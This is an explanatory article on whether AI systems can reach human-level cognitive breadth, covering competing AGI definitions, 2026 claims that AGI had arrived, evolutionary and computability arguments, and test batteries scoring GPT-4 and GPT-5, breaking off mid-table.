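# Whether AI systems will reach human-level cognitive breadth, and what evolutionary analogies add

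## What human-level breadth means, and how evolution enters the debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an artificial intelligence (AI) system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, including reasoning, remembering, planning, using language and learning something new. A single person can follow a film, budget for a holiday, pick up a card game in an evening and, with some years of study, practise law. Researchers disagree about whether one AI system can cover that range, whether engineers will build one soon, and whether they already have. Evolution enters the debate because it produced the only minds known to have this range, and people on several sides take that history as evidence. The debate is about what systems can do; their goals and whether they are conscious are separate subjects.

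### Breadth and level of performance

Cognitive breadth is the range of different mental abilities and kinds of task that a system can handle, which is separate from how well it performs them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts a pocket calculator, which beats everyone alive at arithmetic but can do nothing else, with the first large language models, programs that generate text, which were barely articulate but could take on almost any subject. Todd, in the early 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, describes a chess program that plays badly as narrow and weak and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as narrow and strong, and adds that a system could also be both general and strong.

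Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a research field, observes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow AI system when its context or task changes even slightly.

High skill in a machine misleads observers because in people it is a sign of breadth. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that would also help with many other tasks. A chess program's strength may come from its programmers instead. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence in a machine unless that task is learning many new tasks.

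Current AI systems are far better than people at some abilities and worse at others, which makes human-level breadth harder to judge. Averaging across abilities would hide the gaps that matter to that judgment. A system that outperformed every mathematician but could not remember yesterday's conversation would not have human-level breadth, even if its average score matched a person's.

### Definitions of AGI

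Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, first used the term AGI in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about future military technology. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could do almost any part of an operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, and Goertzel used it as the title of a 2007 book. The book's definition is largely about learning, whereas Gubrud's is about the work a system could take over. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the book's AGI as a system with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems and learn to solve ones it did not know about when it was created.

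In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, defined intelligence entirely in terms of learning, as skill-acquisition efficiency. His reason is that a system with enough built-in knowledge or training data can reach any level of skill at a fixed task and still be unable to generalise. In outline, his formula divides the difficulty of generalising to a task by the sum of the system's priors (what it knew at the start) and its experience, then averages this ratio over the tasks within some scope. Two systems that play a game equally well can therefore differ greatly in intelligence if one needed an afternoon of practice and the other several lifetimes.

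Google DeepMind's scheme, set out in *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), grades AI systems by what they can do across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, regardless of how they acquired those abilities. The lowest grade of AGI, "emerging", is for a system equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists the higher thresholds: "competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "expert" at the 90th, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" beyond all humans. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counts as a virtuoso narrow AI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme has fine grades of depth but classifies breadth only as narrow or general. They propose five degrees of breadth instead, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes as based on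 the number and diversity of tasks an agent masters.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for AGI at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility is breadth and proficiency is depth. It divides cognition into ten components, such as general knowledge, visual processing and long-term memory storage, and gives each a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57%. Equal weights reward breadth, so a system that surpassed every living mathematician would earn only ten points out of 100 for it. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economic performance, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*).

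| Definition | What it measures | Whom it compares with |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Usefulness wherever work needs human intelligence | No stated group; in effect, humanity as a whole |
| Legg and Goertzel | Solving varied problems and learning new ones | Nobody |
| Chollet | Efficiency in learning new skills | A person with similar innate knowledge |
| Morris | Performance on most non-physical tasks | Skilled adults; at the top level, all humans |
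| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten components of cognition | One well-educated adult |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten cognitive faculties | A representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education, so that the median adult is one possible bar |
| OpenAI Charter | Most economically valuable work | People who do that work |

Todd defends the comparison with skilled adults by arguing that employers hire specialists, not people picked at random. But each task has different specialists, and nobody is a middling lawyer, translator and chemist at once. A system that reached the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks would therefore have a range that no individual has. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding the combined knowledge of all educated people. They also leave out physical skills.

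Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested one claim against several families of AGI definition. The claim was that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, it held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under DeepMind-style definitions, under test batteries like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, and under Chollet's definition. It could not be judged under the economic definition without data on AI replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and the systems have improved since, so the individual verdicts are weak evidence. The explanation for why the verdicts differ is more reliable. The phrase "better than humans at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions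 of access and effort.

Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point" at which to draw the line, since nothing suggests that people are the pinnacle of intelligence. Todd gives a practical reason for drawing it there. An AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, whereas one that can do almost everything they do could act on its own and would be more like an addition to the workforce.

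### Possible, near, or already here

People arguing about AGI often conflate three claims: that a machine with human-level breadth is possible in principle, that engineers will build one soon, and that they already have. The first means that nothing in logic or physics rules out such a machine. The second depends on methods, money, computing power and the difficulty of the remaining problems. Evidence for one claim can be useless for the others. For example, an argument that such a machine is possible doesn't show when it will be built, and a current system's failure at some task is evidence against the third claim but not the first.

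People easily confuse the claim that human-level AI has arrived with claims about whether it is possible or how soon it will come, as an exchange from November 2026 shows. After a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic and its model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that no car yet drives itself everywhere, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to an eight-year-old, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*. LeCun's examples are evidence against arrival only if human-level breadth includes physical skills, and they do not show that such machines are impossible or far off. Todd treats the claims separately. He denies that AGI existed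 in early 2026, but in the same essay he gives about a 25% chance that AI will be able to automate AI research before 2029, which he thinks could bring fully general AI soon afterwards.

### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He was no more exact in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President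 Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) counts this as his third such declaration. In March, Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. His September post did not mention that test, which an analyst told Roytburg remains hypothetical until an AI builds such a company. OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the announcement. Huang plainly has one, which is a good reason to want him to state his criterion, but it does not show that he is wrong.

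*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, so whether Astra counts as AGI depends on the standard a reader applies. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI came with language, because a model that has mastered language can take on an open-ended set of questions. By that standard Astra qualifies, and so did much weaker models of 2023. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that by the standard of the well-educated adult, "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". His example was three hours he spent supervising a model as it moved his music playlists, but that model was GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor. By Chollet's standard, the relevant tests are those of learning in unfamiliar environments, such as ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra did very well. OpenAI made no formal claim in its launch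 materials to have met the Charter's definition.

Human-level breadth also requires that the abilities belong to one system. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it, so AGI Society rightly declines to credit Astra with the discovery.

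So Brockman and Halperin could agree on every test result and still disagree about AGI. Their disagreement is partly about words, but once someone specifies the people, tasks and conditions, the rest is a matter of measurement.

### Natural selection and the training of models

Individuals of a species differ, and parents pass some of those differences on to their offspring. Through natural selection, inherited differences that help individuals survive and reproduce tend to become more common over generations. Mutations, which are changes in the genetic material, supply new variants whether or not they are useful, and the process has no foresight. The genome is all the genetic material an organism inherits. A human genome guides the growth of a brain, but it doesn't contain chess openings or French vocabulary. People acquire those through lifetime learning, which is everything a person or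 animal learns after conception.

People have long argued about how much of human ability comes from evolution and how much from learning. Chollet describes two extreme views, that the mind is a collection of special-purpose mechanisms developed by evolution and that it is a blank slate, and considers both probably wrong. The question affects any comparison between humans and machines. When LeCun compared a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice with the billions of hours of data available to car makers, one reader replied that the teenager had already had 17 years of training. Evolution had also shaped the teenager's eyes and reflexes.

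A present-day AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The first and largest stage of training a language model is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the possible next words. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over enormous quantities of text. Predicting text well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, so the model acquires both.

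Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems, a checking program or a human judge scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Alan Turing proposed something similar in 1950, a "child machine" that a teacher would educate with rewards and punishments. Brockman told Stratechery that Turing's passage helped draw him to the field. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed while people use the model. Much of what it picks up later survives only as written notes. The harness, the software that feeds the model inputs and carries out its actions, stores these notes and gives them back to the model.

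### Three uses of evolution

Researchers disagree about whether pretraining corresponds to evolution, to childhood or to neither. The answer matters a great deal because people use evolution to argue quite different things.

Some treat human evolution as proof that human-level breadth is possible in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues regard humans as the only existing example of general intelligence. Humans are also physical systems, produced by a process without foresight. If one kind of physical system can have human-level breadth, the argument goes, engineers should in principle be able to build a different kind that has it too. A critic can reply that brains may have some property that computers cannot reproduce, or that a thing can exist without anyone being able to work out how to build it.

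Researchers also use evolution to estimate how hard it is to produce intelligence. Life existed for billions of years before any species did mathematics, which might mean that intelligence is very hard to find, or only that natural selection did not favor it. To refine their estimates, researchers have asked which mental abilities evolved independently in separate lineages, and how much computation it would take to repeat evolution's search. Selection bias complicates all these estimates, because they can only be made on a planet where intelligence evolved.

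The remaining use of evolution is as a guide to how AI might reach human-level breadth. Which abilities evolved first, which pressures favoured them, and what the genome provides rather than learning might suggest what engineers should build. Burnell and colleagues use human cognition as their template for testing AI, but they expect that parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to artificial systems and that such systems will have processes people lack.

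Evolution, as a proof of possibility, supports only the claim that human-level breadth can exist in a machine. How hard that breadth was to evolve bears on how soon engineers might achieve it, and so does the path evolution took, if following it would save them work. Evolutionary history cannot show whether Astra or any other system already has human-level breadth, which requires choosing a definition and testing the system against it.

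## Theoretical arguments about whether a machine can have the full human range

The most general argument that a machine could have human-level breadth comes from the theory of computation, the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can do. According to this argument, the brain is a physical object, so some program has the brain's abilities. Some critics reject the argument because of a theorem in logic. Others accept it but argue that nobody could ever find the program.

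### Simulating a brain

In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, following a fixed table of rules. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can compute anything that a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. The thesis concerns only these procedures and does not cover brains. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a physical version, in which a universal computer can perfectly simulate any "finitely realizable" physical system, roughly one with limited size and resources. Turing's machine cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems, so Deutsch described a universal quantum computer that could. An ordinary computer can still approximate a quantum one to any desired accuracy, though this often takes an enormous amount of time.

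Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reconstruct the argument from these ideas in order to attack it. It has three premises:

- The human brain is a finitely realizable physical system.
- Physical laws govern how its state changes over time.
- A universal computer can simulate any such system to any desired accuracy.

If all three hold, some program reproduces what a brain does. To conclude that a machine can have human cognitive breadth, we also need the premise that a simulated brain can do the cognitive work of a real one. It is easier to accept that a simulation can replace the original for thinking than for most other processes, because a simulated brain that works out a tax bill produces the actual figure, while a simulated storm produces no actual rain.

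Landgrebe and Smith point out that the premise about universal computers is an unproved conjecture about physics. Someone who rejects it has to suppose that some physical process cannot be computed and that human thought depends on that process. They also note that a full quantum description of the brain would have to cover roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and everything outside the brain that affects it. This rules out particle-by-particle simulation as an engineering plan, but it does not affect the conclusion, which is only that a suitable program exists. A far simpler program might have the same abilities.

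The universal approximation theorem, a result about neural networks, has the same limitation. It shows that a large enough network with a single hidden layer can match any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as required, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find the right parameters. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread" in discussing arguments of this sort.

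### The objection from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that human mathematicians can do something no program can, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued the same from 1989 onwards. Both relied on a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof that a machine could check. For any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system proved G, it would contradict itself. Since the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

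Suppose a program captures everything a certain mathematician can establish about arithmetic. The program corresponds to a formal system, and that system has a sentence G that it cannot prove. The mathematician follows Gödel's reasoning and sees that G is true. So the mathematician can establish something the program cannot, which contradicts the supposition. If the argument worked for every program, the brain would be doing something that computers cannot simulate.

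The standard reply is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove this too. To assert G outright, the mathematician must also know that the system is consistent. Mathematicians have good grounds for believing this of the systems in their textbooks, but the system here is a complete description of one person's mathematical reasoning. It is huge and includes that person's mistakes, so nobody is in a position to certify that it is consistent. Mathematicians do make mistakes, and Gödel's theorem does not limit a program that sometimes asserts falsehoods and later withdraws them.

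In a passage that *Paradigms for computation* quotes, Penrose concludes that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound calculation procedure". This wording allows for the reply that they are using an unsound procedure, or a sound one that they cannot know to be sound. Penrose finds neither option believable. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, describes Penrose's alternative, which is that cognition may well be computation in some sense, but not of a kind that a Turing machine can perform. That is a hypothesis about physics, and it needs evidence from physics. Even if it were correct, it would show only that machines cannot match people at recognising certain mathematical truths, not that a computer could never practise law.

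### A mathematical measure of breadth

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence for any agent whatever, whether human, animal or machine. Their definition, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), adds up an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses an action on the basis of everything observed so far.
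- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

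The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that takes a 10-bit program to describe can add at most 1/1,024 to the score, and one that takes 20 bits can add at most about a millionth. A program that can only play chess earns reward in just one environment, so it scores close to zero. The formula therefore rewards breadth, although not necessarily the breadth that people have. Looking after a nursery class takes a very long program to describe, so it adds almost nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter defend the weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that defence.

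Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. No computer can run AIXI, because finding the programs that fit the observations requires determining what each program eventually outputs. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and Turing proved that no general procedure can identify which ones.

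The complexity K is also uncomputable. Suppose a program could calculate K for any string of symbols. A slightly longer program could then search through all strings and print the first one with a complexity above one million bits. But this longer program is itself a description of the string, and it is far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity is not above a million bits. This contradiction means that no program can calculate K.

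None of this is an obstacle to human-level breadth, because people are not AIXI either. An unreachable maximum leaves plenty of room below it.

### No free lunch

An agent's score under Legg and Hutter's formula depends on how much weight each environment gets. If all environments counted equally, no learner would rank above another. This is roughly the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for learning in 1996. Averaged over every possible relationship between inputs and outputs, all learning methods do equally well on cases outside their training data.

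The example of a learner that knows Monday's weather and has to predict Tuesday's shows why. If each day is either dry or wet, there are four possible worlds.

| Monday (known) | Tuesday (to predict) | Rule "same again" | Rule "the opposite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Dry | Right | Wrong |
| Dry | Wet | Wrong | Right |
| Wet | Dry | Wrong | Right |
| Wet | Wet | Right | Wrong |

Each rule is right in two of the four worlds, as is a rule that always predicts rain. No rule can do better, because each kind of Monday precedes a dry Tuesday in one world and a wet Tuesday in another. This means that no learner can be best at everything.

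Real weather tends to persist, however. In a place where only the dry-dry and wet-wet worlds occur, "same again" is always right and "the opposite" is always wrong. A learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others is called its inductive bias, and learning works when that bias suits the world. A human forecaster also averages two out of four across all the possible worlds, but people still have their range of abilities because they only have to cope with one world. The theorem does not rule out a machine as broad as a person, because that machine would only need to succeed at the problems people can handle, which are a tiny and highly patterned part of all possible problems.

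### Is human intelligence general at all?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, argued in public about how general human intelligence is. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides. LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", because the phrase means human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialised. He said people are under the illusion that they are general. For example, he said, they play chess badly compared with machines because they cannot hold enough possible continuations in memory. He also cited Moravec's paradox, noting that computers mastered calculus decades ago while robots still cannot do what any cat can.

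Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, as the no free lunch theorem implies, any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system's architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and AI foundation models are both approximately Turing machines in this sense. As for chess, he found it more remarkable that people had invented the game, along with science and the 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

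Much of the dispute is about which comparison to make. LeCun compares people with the best possible performance, by which standard they are specialists, while Hassabis considers the variety of things they have learned to do, which is hard to call narrow. His appeal to Turing machines supports his case less than it seems to, because a laptop with unlimited time and memory could also run any program. This kind of generality does not distinguish a broad mind from a machine that still needs someone to write its software. What people can learn in a lifetime, with the memory they have, is a better guide to their breadth.

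LeCun has held this view for some time. He told a Paris audience that human intelligence is "actually quite specialized", according to a transcript in *AMI not AGI?*. He later co-wrote a paper that attributes this specialisation to evolution and proposes a different goal, as The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. If he is right, "general" describes human intelligence poorly, but matching it becomes easier in principle because a machine would need a narrower range of abilities. LeCun separately doubts present methods, and he and Hassabis were closer on present systems than their exchange suggests. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said present systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026).

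### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that cognition is computation and do not rely on Gödel's theorem. They argue that nobody can obtain a human-like program by training on human data, because the task is intractable. A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, and a faster computer barely helps.

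Dr. Ingenia is an imaginary engineer who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she has time for, and she can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. She also knows that a suitable program exists. In the formal version of her task, called AI-by-Learning, situations and behaviours are both strings of n ones and zeros. For each situation, some behaviours are human-like, meaning that a person might show them. Given examples from a distribution D of situations and behaviours, she must find a program no larger than a given size K that picks a human-like behaviour more often than chance.

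The standard is deliberately low. She needs only a non-negligible probability of success, and her program needs to beat chance only by a non-negligible margin, such as 1/n. If situations are 1,000 bits long (n = 1,000) and one of two possible behaviours is human-like, a program that is right 50.1% of the time would be good enough.

The proof connects this task with an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, a source supplies strings, each labeled 0 or 1. The source is guaranteed to fit one of two cases: either some efficient program of size at most k always predicts the label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which case holds. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two cases are very different.

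Suppose, then, that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Run the learning method on samples from the source, several times over.
3. Test each program it produces on fresh samples and keep the most accurate.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats chance, and "chance" if it does not.

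When a perfect program exists, the learning method must find a better-than-chance program often enough for repeated runs to produce one. When none exists, no program of the permitted size can pass the test. The procedure therefore gives the right answer with high probability, and each step is fast. But Hirahara's result rules out a fast procedure for Perfect-vs-Chance, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

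Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that claims of AGI's inevitability are false, and that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that gets human behaviour wrong in exponentially many situations. They write that if a system seems human-like, its testers have not been critical enough. This criticism is relevant to experiments such as CogGym, which give people and models the same tasks. A later article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the claim that near-term systems can only be decoys.

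### What the proof assumes about human behaviour

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, a reply later published in the same journal, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the error lies in how the proof treats D. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets D be any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples. Human chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes people look at have a regular structure, whereas an arbitrary distribution need not have any pattern that a learner could use. The reduction requires a method that works for every such distribution, but Dr. Ingenia needs only one that works for human behaviour.

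To show that the proof must be wrong somewhere, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs for training image classifiers. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but neural networks have done it successfully since 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark images from light ones.

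It is a mistake to infer that a particular problem is hard because it belongs to a class that is hard as a whole. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) similarly notes that the computational hardness of finding proofs is a result about a problem with infinitely many instances. People and AI systems still prove individual theorems.

Language models also pose a problem for the paper's claims about existing systems. Almost every string of symbols is gibberish, so a string picked at random has practically no chance of being a sensible reply. A model that replied sensibly to one question in a hundred would beat chance by a wide margin, and current models do far better than that. Performance at one problem size cannot refute a theorem about how the resources needed grow with problem size. But van Rooij and colleagues also write that today's systems fail to capture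 human behaviour "even approximately", which is very hard to believe given that their own standard is only to beat chance.

One answer to Guerzhoy is that D is not completely arbitrary, because the proof covers only distributions that an efficient process could generate, and human brains are presumably efficient processes. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij considers this restriction important. But the restriction is too weak to save the conclusion, because it also allows the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that a learner can find no usable pattern, and nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour is like that.

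Another possible repair to the argument is to point out that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any algorithm, including one that scrambles its input. Guerzhoy doubts that they carry out arbitrary algorithms in practice. When people do follow a complicated algorithm, they write down the intermediate steps, and a learner that has those steps faces an easier problem. No machine or other person could predict what someone will write when they encrypt a message with a secret random key, so a machine that failed at this would not be missing any part of the human range.

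Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Nobody has produced a repaired proof, which would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that the actual distribution of human behaviour is hard to learn, whatever the learner's inductive bias.

### Whether evolved minds count against the proof

Physical processes on Earth have already produced human minds. The philosopher David Chalmers argues from this that human-level AI is feasible, and Guerzhoy uses it to dispute claims of intractability. His argument draws on an open question in computer science, whether P equals NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, and intractability proofs generally rely on that belief or a stronger one. Guerzhoy reasons that if producing organisms with human-level language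 is intractable, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. He finds it easier to believe that P equals NP.

Evolution could have produced human minds without P equalling NP and without extraordinary luck, a possibility the dilemma leaves out. Intractability describes how the resources needed grow across a whole family of problems, and an intractable problem can have easy instances. Evolution produced human minds once, at one level of complexity, over billions of years and with a planet full of organisms. Natural selection also didn't solve AI-by-Learning, because it had no samples of human behaviour to imitate. Van Rooij and colleagues can therefore accept everything biologists believe about human origins without giving up their theorem.

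Their broader conclusion is harder to defend. They write in their abstract that creating human-level cognition, meaning in machines, is "intrinsically computationally intractable", but the theorem covers only learning from examples. Children challenge this conclusion more than evolution does, because they learn human behaviour from human examples within two decades. So at least one kind of learner, with the inductive bias that a human genome provides, can handle the actual distribution. Evolution may have needed enormous resources to find that bias, and the theorem does not establish whether engineers can find a suitable one with fewer.

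### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith concede that their position is compatible with simulating a brain in principle, but they deny that anyone could obtain the model. Brains and their surroundings are complex systems, which keep changing in ways that depend on their history. Such systems are non-ergodic, meaning that what happens along one path over time can differ from the average over all possible paths. They illustrate this with a repeated gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, yet the typical player loses about 5% a round, because a win followed by a loss leaves 0.9 of the original stake. Machine learning relies on future cases coming from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that future cases do not do so in a non-ergodic world, so good results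 in training do not guarantee good results later, and AGI is impossible.

A machine might still succeed without a guarantee that it will. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply to the book in which Landgrebe and Smith first made their case, Rapaport (2023) argues that they show at most that current mathematics cannot model a brain perfectly. He considers this a practical difficulty, not a logical impossibility like the one Turing proved. A machine would not need a perfect model. People drive cars, hold conversations and manage in a complex world with partial and often mistaken models of it, and an artificial system would only have to do about as well. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that human brains respond adequately to situations for which they had no preparation. They predict that machines will fail when tests use continually renewed material from outside the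 training data, which experiments can check.

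## Tests that score AI systems across many abilities

Theory has not ruled out a machine with the full range of human abilities, so whether any existing system has that range has to be tested. Psychologists have tested the range of people's abilities for more than a century. They use batteries of short tests, each of which targets one ability by asking people to do something like repeat a list of digits or find the rule behind a series of shapes. Several research groups have adapted this approach to AI.

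### From a battery to a single score

The best-supported theory behind these batteries, Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, grew out of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which test scores rise and fall together. For example, people who know a lot of words also tend to know a lot of history, so the method treats vocabulary and history tests as measures of one broad ability. People who are strong in one broad ability also tend to be strong in the others, and psychologists call what the abilities share general intelligence, or *g*. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the resulting hierarchy, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

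Hendrycks and colleagues' October 2025 test for AGI covers ten abilities based on this theory. Each ability is worth ten points, divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, gets four points for induction, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people believe, one for planning and one for working out unstated rules from feedback. The test consists of task descriptions and sample questions, with no fixed question set or automatic marking. A grader tries the tasks on an AI system, using the best tests available at the time, and judges whether it can do them, so two graders can arrive at different totals.

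An AGI score of 100% represents an imagined person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than most graduates could manage. Unlike an IQ score, the AGI score doesn't compare the test-taker with a large sample of people who took the same test. A score of 57% therefore does not mean that a model has beaten 57% of people, and there is no reason to think the model is 57% of the way to AGI in time or effort.

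Aguilera Briones considers it a strength that the definition fixes its ten abilities in advance, because nobody can then drop those at which a favoured system does badly without declaring a revision. The abilities' weights are more arbitrary. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist and co-author of the AGI definition, has published a standard list of broad abilities in which storing and retrieving long-term memories is a single ability. The AGI test counts them separately, so long-term memory makes up a fifth of the score. Merging the two would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 61%.

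### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction; learning rules from feedback |
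| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Mostly sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everywhere |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Making things up; some kinds of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Spatial reasoning; half of perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Sounds within words; rhythm; music |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
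| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

Most of the gain came from mathematics, reasoning and hearing, while long-term memory did not improve. The storage tests measure whether a model recalls details from an earlier session, such as the name of a person the user introduced yesterday, the ending of a draft novel, or a formatting standard agreed that week. A model with fixed parameters starts each session without any of this information. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to amnesia.

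Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how users work around a model's lack of long-term memory by pasting whole codebases or long histories into its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. This takes a lot of computation, and the researchers argue that it fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" because a strength covers for a missing ability and makes the system seem broader than it is. Another example is letting a model search for facts it would otherwise invent.

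### How an average can hide a zero

Suppose a test covers five abilities and two systems take it.

| Ability | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 100 | 80 |
| Reasoning | 100 | 80 |
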